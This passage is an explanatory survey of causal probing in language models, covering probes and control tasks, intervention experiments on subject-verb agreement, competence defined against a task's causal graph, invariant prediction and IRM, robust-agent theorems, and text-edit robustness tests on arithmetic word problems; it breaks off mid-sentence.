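# Causal probing of language models: testing behaviour against a task's causal graph

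## Probes, interventions and competence

Causal probing is a family of methods for finding out which information a language model relies on when it produces an answer. An experimenter changes a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, either in the text or inside the model, and checks whether the answer changes. The approach grew out of plain probing, which reads information out of a model without changing its behaviour. Some researchers now also specify which properties should matter for a task, so that they can score a model on whether it reaches its answers for the right reasons.

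*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences such as "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which the model must choose between "opens" and "open" for the hidden word. This kind of sentence was chosen because it is close to the simplest case available. In English, the verb agrees with the subject, "boy", so the number of "keys" doesn't affect it. Linguists call a noun like "keys" an attractor because it is closer to the verb than the subject is and differs from the subject in number.

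### From text to a prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called self-attention moves information between positions. For every token, the model computes how much weight to give to other tokens and mixes in their vectors accordingly. A large weight on "boy" at the masked position would bring the subject's grammatical number to the place where the verb belongs.

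At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state and written h, or hˡ for layer l. After the last layer, an output step converts the hidden state at the masked position into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The experimenter then compares the probabilities of "opens" and "open".

During training, the model predicts a word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Most well-known models predict the next token from the preceding ones. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the probing literature, instead predicts masked words from the text on both sides.

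This procedure includes no explicit rule about subjects or grammatical number. A model could learn the rule of English grammar or the habit of matching the verb to the nearest noun, which gives the right answer whenever that noun has the same number as the subject. Millière describes a 2016 experiment by Linzen and colleagues in which an older type of language model did reasonably well on ordinary sentences but much worse than chance on sentences with four attractors. BERT later handled such sentences almost perfectly. That is good evidence that BERT doesn't rely on the nearest-noun habit, but it doesn't show what BERT does instead, and most tasks have no test set that separates the rule from its shortcuts so clearly.

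### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, Z, from hidden states. To probe for the subject's grammatical number, the researcher collects many sentences, labels each subject as singular or plural, runs the sentences through the language model and stores the hidden state at the masked position in some layer. The researcher then fits a function from hidden states to labels and tests it on new sentences. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state plus a constant, w·h + b, and classifies the subject as plural if the result is positive. Nonlinear probes, usually small neural networks called multilayer perceptrons, can detect more complicated encodings. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, state the strong form of the assumption behind probing, that a model represents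 a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

One problem with this is that the probe itself learns. If the hidden state preserves the whole sentence, a flexible enough classifier can learn almost any task from it. In his blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, John Hewitt compares the model to a camera. Training a network to recognise objects in photographs doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise them.

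*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, on part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 labels, such as singular noun. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label for every occurrence of the word. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed on them only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

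Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones. Their multilayer perceptron scored 97.3 and 92.8. The perceptron, the more powerful probe, was only 0.1 points better on the real labels but far better at memorising the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores "selectivity", but later authors use that word for a quality of interventions, so this section uses "gap" instead. Cutting the perceptron's internal layer from 1,000 units to 10 widened its gap from 4.5 points to 16.6, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

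The gap also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer scored 0.6 points higher on part-of-speech tagging than probes on its second, but the gap was 5.4 points larger in the second layer. The first layer may score higher because it is closer to the input and makes individual words easier to identify, rather than because it holds better part-of-speech information. Hewitt adds that these numbers reopen the question of which layer holds better part-of-speech information but don't settle it.

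In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs baselines but objected that the control task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. The objection seems right, and it makes the exact size of the accuracy gap between the linguistic task and the control task hard to interpret. But it does little to show that high accuracy is good evidence by itself.

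### Readable but unused

Even if a probe passes every such check and the hidden state does contain the number of the subject, the model may not use it. A researcher could train one probe for the number of "boy" and another for the number of "keys", find both highly accurate, and still not know which number determines the verb's form.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created this situation deliberately. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on new sentences. For one network, the probe reached 82.8 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. When the same network was trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses, the probe reached 82.9 percent. Much of the tense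 information appears to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors instead lowered tense accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent.

Those networks were small and predate today's models, but the problem has persisted. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9 percent of the trials where a model had picked the wrong one from about fifty candidates. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (November 2026) still includes as standard background the warnings that probes can memorise and that a model may not use the information a probe finds.

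The mismatch can also occur inside a single successful probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truth and falsehood in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to split the model's hidden state into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing sixteen features from the overlap flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, while removing sixteen that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the first two figures became 12 and 8.5 percent, so the exact ratio is not reliable,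 but the order of the three groups stayed the same.

A probe can be very accurate and still fail to respond as it should, as a case from robotics shows. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. A linear probe explained 95 percent of the variance in task progress, which they defined as the fraction of time remaining before the task is complete. Even powerful probes on the same layer did far worse when the researchers shuffled the labels, so memorisation does not explain the probe's accuracy.

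Then they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and left the images as they were. An arm moving towards the pear is making no progress with the apple, so the probe's reading should have changed, but it barely did. The probe was most likely relying on the images alone. The team then retrained a probe on a deeper layer, adding examples with swapped instructions that they labelled as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the swap, but it now explained only 33 percent of the variance on ordinary trials. They also tried editing the hidden state to represent more progress. Probes on later layers did not detect the change, and the arm's movements did not shift towards later stages of the task. This last result is narrow, as they tested one direction of change at one layer and one strength, all in simulation.

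However, according to an appendix, the robot model itself ignored the swapped instruction in all ten episodes of the fruit task and kept reaching for the original fruit. The first probe's insensitivity to the instruction therefore matched the model's behaviour and can't all be attributed to a flaw in the probe. But the retrained probe could tell the instructions apart, so the hidden states contained information about them that the arm's movements did not reflect.

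### Setting a property

Causal probing tests what happens when an experimenter changes a property, rather than whether the property is readable. In the notation of causal inference, do(Z = z') means that the experimenter sets the property Z to the value z', rather than selecting cases where Z already has that value. For example, sentences with plural subjects differ from sentences with singular ones in many ways besides number, and setting the number directly is an attempt to hold the other properties fixed. For a model M and input x, the experimenter compares the original probabilities, P_M(· | x), with the probabilities after the intervention, P_M(· | x, do(Z = z')).

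The experimenter can intervene on the text by changing "boy" to "boys" and running the model again. Alternatively, the experimenter can leave the text unchanged and alter the hidden state at some layer, usually with the help of a probe, then let the remaining layers compute the output from it. There are two kinds of hidden-state intervention. A removal intervention, written do(Z = 0), tries to erase the property, so that the hidden state no longer indicates either singular or plural. A counterfactual intervention tries to change the encoded value, for instance from singular to plural.

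Two imaginary models show what such a test can reveal. One picks the verb by the subject and the other by the nearest noun.

| Intervention on "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" | Model that follows the subject | Model that follows the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| None | opens | open |
| do(number of "boy" = plural) | open | open |
| do(number of "keys" = singular) | opens | opens |

After either intervention, both models give the grammatical answer, so they can be distinguished only by whether their answers changed. Making "boy" plural changes only the first model's answer, and making "keys" singular changes only the second's. This assumes that the edit alters the intended number and nothing else, which is easy to arrange in a table and much harder in a network.

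### Competence and performance

The idea that behaviour doesn't always reflect the knowledge behind it is older than language models. Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in actual situations. A tired speaker who says "the boy with the keys open the door" has made a slip but still knows the agreement rule. Chomsky held that performance directly reflects competence only under idealised conditions, without factors such as distraction and limited memory.

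A language model's performance can overstate or understate its competence. A model that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun will look competent on a test with no attractors. Millière describes a study in which versions of GPT-3 did poorly when researchers asked them outright whether sentences were grammatical. Other researchers paired each of the same sentences with a minimally different one and compared the probabilities that language models assigned to the two. By that measure, the models were close to perfect on most of the constructions.

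Millière doubts that the distinction transfers exactly to language models. Human lapses often come from temporary conditions, and a badly chosen test question is not quite such a condition. He finds closer parallels when a model's hidden state encodes the wrong number and correcting it fixes the answer, or when several internal mechanisms compete to determine the output.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai keep the contrast in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), but define a model as competent at a task to the extent that its behaviour depends on the properties that determine the correct answer, and on no others. When the task is choosing a verb, the number of the subject is such a property. The phrase "a genus of apes" in "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates" is irrelevant, so a competent model should give the same verb with or without it. A person has to specify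 the relevant properties in advance, as a task graph, and intervention experiments can then estimate how competent the model is.

This notion of competence is more demanding than Chomsky's in one respect, because a model gets no credit for knowledge it never uses. If a model has the right answer in its final layer but outputs the wrong one, a Chomskyan might say that it had the knowledge and failed to apply it. Under the definition of Davies and colleagues, the model is less competent at that task. They define competence this way because they expect a model that relies on the properties that determine the answer to cope better with distribution shift. Under distribution shift, the inputs differ from those in training, and an association that used to hold, such as the one between a verb and its nearest noun, may no longer do so.

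## Writing down a task's causal graph

Davies and colleagues write a task graph as a structural causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for computing each variable from the ones that point to it. The arrows can't form a loop. They call the task graph a "competence graph".

### From a list of properties to a graph

Building a task graph starts with a list of properties that might matter. For "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the list could include the number of the subject, the number of the nearest noun and the presence of the phrase "with the keys". The next step is to divide the list into causal properties, Zc, which determine the correct answer, and environmental properties, Ze, which help shape the sentence but don't determine the answer. In this example, only the subject's number is causal.

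Then come the arrows. Every property gets an arrow to the text, x, because changing any of them changes the sentence. Only the causal properties lead to the correct answer, y, either directly or through other properties. In symbols:

x ~ P(x | Zc, Ze)

y ~ P(y | Zc)

The symbol ~ means that the value on the left comes from the probability distribution on the right. Leaving Ze out of the second line amounts to claiming that changing the number of "keys" never changes the correct verb.

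An environmental property can still be correlated with the answer. Davies and colleagues allow for an unobserved confounder, S, that influences both y and Ze. S might be the topic of a text. For example, an article about carpentry tends to have plural subjects, such as "hammers" and "nails", and other plural nouns near them. A model could predict the verbs in such an article fairly well from the nearby nouns instead of the subjects, and then do badly on a different topic.

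Besides a common cause, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) distinguish two other sources of such correlations in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. The answer can cause the misleading feature, as when a publicist uses stock phrases because a film is a thriller. Data selection can also create the correlation. If an editor removes odd-looking sentences, and sentences with attractors look odd, the nearest noun will predict the verb in the remaining sentences, although neither affects the other.

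Whether a property is causal or environmental depends on the task. When the task is to choose "is" or "are" after "orangutans", the subject's number is causal. When the task is to name a category that orangutans belong to, as in "orangutans are [MASK]", the subject's number is environmental, because the same categories are correct for "an orangutan". The causal property is then hypernymy, the relation between a kind of thing and a wider class that contains it. Number is environmental here only if y is defined so that "primate" and "primates" count as the same answer.

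### A shortcut that works nine times in ten

Suppose a training set has 1,000 sentences, and in 900 of them the nearest noun has the same grammatical number as the subject. A model that makes the verb agree with the subject gets all 1,000 verbs right, and a model that makes it agree with the nearest noun gets 900 right. In a second set of 1,000 sentences, the two nouns match in number in only 100. The first model still gets every verb right, but the second gets only 100 right.

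| How often the nearest noun matches the subject | Accuracy of the model that follows the subject | Accuracy of the model that follows the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

The top row is the hardest case because the nouns always match, so the two models give the same answer to every sentence. Collecting more sentences of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them, and neither would a test set from the same source. Both rules are equally accurate on the training data, so which one a network learns depends on which is easier for it to learn. Only a sentence in which the nouns differ can separate the models, and since the data contains none, an experimenter has to make one by intervening.

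At 90 percent, the training data contain 100 sentences that contradict the shortcut. A network might still learn the shortcut first, or learn a mixture of the two rules, and an overall accuracy of 97 or 98 percent would look like success.

### Predictions that survive a change of setting

The theory behind this example predates its use on language models. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a known fact about causal models. If an experimenter intervenes on any variables except the target, the distribution of the target given all its direct causes stays the same. They write this as

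Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ, εᵉ)

where e stands for an environment, meaning a set of data collected under one set of conditions, X contains the direct causes of the target Y, and ε is random noise. The causes can have any distribution. The function g and the distribution of the noise must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the causes.

In the verb example, the relationship between subject and verb is invariant, because a plural subject goes with a plural verb 100 percent of the time in both sets of sentences. The relationship between the nearest noun and the verb changes from one set to the other. If singular and plural are equally common, a plural nearest noun goes with a plural verb 90 percent of the time in one set and 10 percent in the other.

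Peters and colleagues use this to search for causes. Their method tests every subset of the variables, keeps the subsets that predict the target in the same way in all environments, and returns only the variables that all of these subsets share. If the environments are identical, too many subsets pass the test, and they usually have no variable in common, so the method returns no causes. This is the right result, because identical environments provide no evidence about what would happen in a different one.

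The guarantee covers the complete set of direct causes and can fail if any are missing. In English, for example, "I" is singular but takes "open" rather than "opens", so the subject's grammatical person, as well as its number, is a direct cause of the verb's form. If 30 percent of the singular subjects in a novel are "I", a singular subject goes with "opens" only 70 percent of the time, while in an encyclopedia the figure may be close to 100 percent. A task graph that includes number but not person therefore lacks the invariance it's supposed to capture. Researchers can repair it by adding person to the graph or by restricting the task to subjects like "the boy".

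Indirect causes are also a problem. Davies and colleagues count a property as causal if any path leads from it to y, whereas Peters and colleagues prove invariance only for y's direct causes. For example, the number of objects a writer has in mind affects the subject's grammatical number, which determines the verb form. But "scissors" is plural even when there is only one pair. A model that relied on the number of objects would be using a causal property by Davies and colleagues' definition, but would get the verb wrong for a single pair of scissors. Changing only the grammatical number would reveal this reliance, as long as the graph lists the two properties separately.

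Finally, the confounder S must affect y only through the causal properties, as the second equation of the task graph implies. If S affected y directly, P(y | Zc) could change when S changed.

### Training for invariance

Peters and colleagues assume that someone has already measured the relevant variables, but a neural network receives pixels or tokens. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to make a network find the invariant features itself. Their example is a classifier of cows and camels. In one set of photographs, 80 percent of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another set, from a different country, 90 percent do. If an engineer pools the two sets, grass is a good clue and the network will probably use it. An engineer who keeps them separate can see that the link between cows and grass varies.

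A second example shows why ordinary training can prefer the wrong variable. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise has variance σ² in X₁ and in Y, and variance 1 in X₂. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables is

X₁ / (σ² + 1) + σ²X₂ / (σ² + 1)

When σ² is 10, the most accurate predictor of Y gives X₂ a weight of 0.91, and when σ² is 20, it gives 0.95. In both environments, it relies mainly on X₂, which is an effect of Y. Predicting Y from X₁ alone is less accurate, but the weight on X₁ is always 1, and this is the only rule that still works if somebody sets X₂ to a million.

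Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, looks for a representation of the input, Φ, such that a single classifier on top of it is the best possible classifier in every environment at once. Solving that problem exactly is very hard, so the practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. The gradient shows whether scaling the predictions up or down would reduce this error. If it would, the predictor isn't optimal in that environment, and the second term penalises it. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and invariance.

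*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that this often fails. It analysed data divided much as in a task graph, into invariant features, whose relation to the answer is fixed, and environmental features, whose relation to the answer varies. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features. Otherwise it relies partly on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only environmental features even has a lower training error than the right one. Natural text has so many incidental properties that a handful of data sources would provide far too few environments.

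Their nonlinear result is worse for IRM. They constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM objective and almost matches the right predictor on the training distribution, but whose accuracy is close to zero where the environmental correlations reverse. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training.

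These objections apply to a method of finding invariant features, whereas a task graph supplies the causal properties in advance. The nonlinear result still matters for causal probing, because if a model can behave correctly on all inputs that resemble its training data but rely on environmental properties elsewhere, interventions that stay close to the training data may not reveal that reliance.

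Experiments on text suggest that IRM can work when the conditions are favourable. Grunenwald and colleagues planted a shortcut in book reviews, news articles and film plots, using each of their three sources of correlation, for nine combinations. They varied the shortcut's strength between two training environments and reversed the shortcut in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. In the book reviews, when the answer generated the shortcut, ordinary training scored 11.7 percent and IRM 67.2. On data like those in training, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ordinary training.

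These experiments had one planted shortcut and two environments, which is roughly what the linear theory requires. Grunenwald and colleagues also kept the language model frozen and trained only a linear classifier on its output. If the shortcut is equally strong in both environments, IRM cannot detect it and reduces to ordinary training. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies of naturally occurring domains, such as genres of text, found little or no advantage for IRM.

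Davies and colleagues expect that training a general-purpose language model to be invariant to properties that one task doesn't need will make it worse at other tasks. For example, naming categories doesn't require the subject's number, but a model that learned to discard it would lose information it needs for grammar. Measuring which properties the model uses in each task avoids this problem.

### What a robust agent must have learned

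Peters and colleagues explain why relying on direct causes should make predictions robust. In the other direction, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that copes with a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret, δ, is how far the expected utility of its policy falls below that of the best possible policy. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. Random mixtures of such interventions also count as shifts. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. If its regret is zero under all of these shifts, its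 decisions determine the whole causal graph upstream of the utility, along with all the probabilities. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate graph, which may lack some of the weaker arrows, and the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

A simple case shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent has to choose between "opens" and "open" without seeing the subject, and 20 percent of subjects are plural. Its best choice is "opens". An experimenter now makes a randomly chosen fraction p of the subjects plural and tells the agent what p is. The share of plural subjects becomes p + 0.2(1 − p), which reaches one half at p = 0.375. An optimal agent switches to "open" at that point. An observer who sees only that the agent switches at 0.375 can calculate that the original share was 20 percent. The full proof uses many such switching points to recover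 the entire graph. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes the intuition as working backwards from the utility to its causes, then to their causes, and so on.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility.
- The best policy depends on how the variables are distributed.
- The agent has low regret under local interventions on every variable, including hidden common causes.
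- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

If the model can see the subject, the second assumption fails for verb agreement unless the rule of grammar itself can change, because following the subject is the best policy whatever the distribution of sentences. So the theorem doesn't imply that a perfectly robust model of agreement has to learn how the grammatical numbers of neighbouring nouns are related, since the rule is enough. The theorem implies more when the model must infer something hidden. Richens and Everitt's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who has to work out how that changes the link between symptoms and diseases.

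Researchers have since relaxed most of the other conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace shifts with goals. They consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals in a fixed environment, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. From its choices, an observer can estimate any transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

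√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needn't have learned a world model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that act randomly and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average over a set of tasks, not on every one. In that setting, an observer can recover what the agent's actions would bring about but not, in general, what would have happened in the same case if it had acted differently. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction its tasks never test.

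Other work drops the assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), the agent sees only its own history, so any information about the shift must be in its memory. Observing the new distribution may not be enough to identify the shift. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads 75 percent of the time. Someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails.

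These theorems don't establish what a particular language model has learned. They apply to agents with low regret across a wide range of shifts or tasks, and a given model may not be one. If it isn't, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that it may lack some causal knowledge, but doesn't identify which part. If an agent does meet the conditions, an observer could reconstruct a causal model from its decisions, but its hidden states may not contain that model in a form that a probe could read or an experimenter could edit.

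Davies and colleagues also want to use competence to infer robustness from a model's use of causal properties, but the main theorem supports the reverse inference, from robustness to causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is sufficient for working out good policies under shifts. But a system can have the information needed to find a good policy without following one, so whether competence scores predict robustness is an empirical question.

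### Choosing the graph

A researcher can take most of the graph for verb agreement from grammar books. Arithmetic word problems are also fairly easy, since the quantities and the operation determine the answer. Many other tasks have no authoritative source for the graph, and even the direction of an arrow can be a matter of judgement. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that in their model the data fit equally well whether the features cause the answer or the answer causes the features. Grunenwald and colleagues treat the text of a news article as the cause of its category, but the genre of a film as the cause of its plot description. Both choices are reasonable, though someone could argue that a newspaper also decides to run a sports story before the text is written, which would make the category a cause of the text.

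A task graph avoids that dispute because it derives both the text and the answer from underlying properties, but people can still disagree about which answers are correct. British speakers often say "the team are winning", while Americans usually say "the team is winning". If the graph allows only the American form, a model of British English would wrongly be scored as less competent.

Some tasks have several correct graphs. To decide whether a price lies between 2 and 3 dollars, a model could compare it with each limit, or it could calculate its distance from 2.50 and check that this is at most 0.50. Both methods always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate variables. Davies and colleagues propose scoring the model against every valid graph and keeping the highest score. This is fair to a model that solves the problem in an unexpected way. However, adding a graph can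 raise the highest score but never lower it, so researchers should choose the graphs before they see the results.

Another problem is that properties are often related. In their study of BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, Davies and colleagues treated 14 relations between words as independent, though they acknowledge that they aren't. For example, something that has leaves is probably a plant, so a model can sensibly use "has leaves" to infer "is a plant". But the graph classes "has leaves" as environmental, so using it lowers the model's score. Davies and colleagues argue that the other 13 relations together may still represent irrelevant associations reasonably well. That is plausible for an average over very different relations, but would be much less convincing for a task whose main environmental property was closely tied to the causal one.

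Interventions are also harder to interpret when properties are related. An experimenter can set "has leaves" to true and "is a plant" to false inside a model, but few sentences describe something with leaves that isn't a plant. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of values may have no corresponding hidden state. The model's output after such an edit could be a reaction to an impossible input and have little to do with the task.

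Researchers could try to recover the graph from the model's behaviour instead of writing it by hand. Davies and colleagues suggest combining their competence score with an existing causal discovery algorithm, such as IGSP. The algorithm would propose a graph, the researchers would measure how well it matched the model's outputs under interventions, and the search would stop once the agreement passed a chosen threshold. Researchers would still have to supply the list of properties and the rule for comparing outputs, but the algorithm would propose the arrows.

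Discovering a causal graph from a model's behaviour would be a good way to describe what the model does, but it can't establish that the model is competent. If a model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, a successful search would find a graph with an arrow from the nearest noun to the verb. The model's behaviour would match that graph almost perfectly, even though the model gets every sentence with an attractor wrong. To find the error, someone has to compare the discovered graph with one from another source, such as a grammar book. Discovery also can't add a property that is missing from the list of candidate variables. If the list omits the grammatical person of the subject, the algorithm has to explain the model's behaviour without it.

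### Modelling the training data and the probe

A task graph covers the text and the correct answer, but not how the language model or the probe learned. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, draw a larger graph that also includes the generation of the training data, the training of the language model on them, and the training and testing of the probe. They wanted to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the language model has learned, the same problem Hewitt and Liang tried to solve with random labels.

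Researchers trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million short programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. Each example gave the starting grid, the final grid and a list of six to ten actions, such as "move" and "turn right". The examples left out the grids in between, which are the hidden variables of the graph. To test whether the model had learned to represent these variables, they used a probe to try to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each step.

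In the larger graph, the rules of the robot's world affect the probe's accuracy through the data that trained the language model, the labels that trained the probe, and the labels in the test. Only the first route shows what the language model learned. To isolate it, Jin and Rinard invented a second world where the same actions had different effects, so that "turn right", for example, turned the robot left. They trained one probe to read the real intermediate states from the language model's hidden states, and another to read the states that would have occurred in the invented world. If the probes only computed the states from the list of actions, they should be equally accurate, because the two worlds are equally complicated. If the probe for the real world is more accurate, the difference must come from the language model's training.

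This is a better control than random labels, since the alternative task has the same structure as the real one. Probes scored higher for the real world than for the invented one in every comparison. Subtracting the invented-world score also reversed the order of the raw scores. The most powerful probe scored about 51 percent on steps where the training data had sometimes shown the grid, because some programs ended there, and about 58 percent on steps where the training data never had. After subtraction, the figures were about 15 points for the first kind of step and 7 for the second, so the higher raw score was not evidence of better knowledge of the unfamiliar steps.

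Jin and Rinard separate these two kinds of steps because training data may fit more than one set of rules. Given a single example, "put marker" could mean "jump to a random location" if a later action brought the robot back and put the marker down. The two sets of rules would produce the same visible data and differ only in a hidden state. A corpus in which the nearest noun always matches the subject is similarly ambiguous, since two agreement rules fit it equally well.

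Jin and Rinard's method compares what a language model learned from its actual training data with what it would have learned from other data. Unlike the method of Davies and colleagues, it doesn't test whether the model uses what it learned when it answers. It is also hard to apply to natural language, because it requires an alternative world that would have produced different text. Jin and Rinard ask, for example, what the data would look like if "dog" were an adverb. By contrast, changing "boy" to "boys" in a sentence doesn't require an alternative version of English.

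## Experiments that edit the text

Experiments that edit the text don't need access to hidden states, so outsiders can run them on both commercial and open models. In *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, Jin (2024) calls such experiments behavioural interpretability and contrasts them with intrinsic interpretability, which inspects and changes a model's internal states.

Two publications from 2020 helped establish the approach. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, includes invariance tests, in which an edit such as changing a person's name shouldn't change the model's prediction, and directional tests, in which an edit should move the prediction in a particular direction. Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, for which experts made small edits to existing test examples that usually changed the correct answer. A test suite needs both edits that should change the answer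 and edits that shouldn't, because a model that gives one answer to everything passes every invariance test, and a model that answers with random numbers nearly always changes its answer when it should.

### A causal graph for word problems

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2023, derived both kinds of edit from a causal graph. In their running example, Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more, and the model must say how many he has then. The graph contains six variables:

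- The template, T, is the text of the problem with blanks for the numbers.
- The operations, O, are the arithmetic that the template calls for, in this case addition.
- The surface form, S, is the rest of the wording, such as the fact that the story is about trees.
- The operands, N, are 12 and 13.
- The true result, G, is 25.
- The prediction, R, is the model's answer.

The template determines O and S, while O and N together determine G. If a model solves the problem correctly, the only arrow into R comes from G. Stolfo and colleagues add arrows from S and N directly to R to represent influences that a correct solver wouldn't have. For example, a model might get 100 + 100 right without doing the addition, because 100 appeared often in its training data.

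In a task graph, O and N are causal properties and S is environmental, but changing a causal property doesn't always change the answer. Replacing 12 + 13 with 10 + 15 changes both operands but keeps the result at 25, while replacing it with 12 + 20 changes the result to 32. The next table shows how three imaginary models would respond.

| Operands | True result | Model that adds correctly | Model that doubles the first number | Model that adds but always gives one too many |
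|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| 10 and 15 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| 12 and 20 | 32 | 32 | 24 | 33 |

The model that doubles the first number changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same and keeps its answer when the correct answer changes.

### Total and direct effects

Stolfo and colleagues summarise such responses in two quantities. The total causal effect of the operands is the average change in the model's output when the experimenter replaces them with random ones. The direct causal effect is the same average, but only over operands that give the original result:

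TCE(N on R) = E[ δ(P, P') ], with n' drawn from P(N)

DCE(N → R) = E[ δ(P, P') ], with n' drawn from P(N | G)

Here E is the average over the new operands n', P is the model's distribution over answers before the edit, P' = P(R | T, do(N = n')) is its distribution afterwards, and δ measures how much P and P' differ. In practice, to estimate the total effect, the researchers picked operands that changed the result, so 12 + 20 would count towards the total effect and 10 + 15 towards the direct effect. A good model has a large total effect, which they call sensitivity, and a small direct effect, which they call robustness.

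Stolfo and colleagues treat the text in the same way. To measure the total effect of T, they swap the template for one with different operations. To measure the direct effect of S, they swap it for one with the same operations. In one example, an order of 6 cases of 17 T-shirts each becomes a fairground ride that costs 6 tickets for each of 17 friends, and the result is 102 in both. The operations are harder to isolate because new operations require new wording, so they never measure the effect of O alone and only compare the total effect of T with the direct effect of S.

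They used two versions of δ. The first, change in prediction, is 1 if the edit changes the model's most probable answer and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the new answer is right. In the table, the model whose answer is always one too high therefore has a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0, the same as the model that adds correctly. Change in prediction measures whether a model's answers follow the true result, so accuracy has to be checked separately, which Stolfo and colleagues did in an appendix.

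The second version, relative change in confidence, does take the right answers into account. If g is the true result before the edit and g' the true result after it, then

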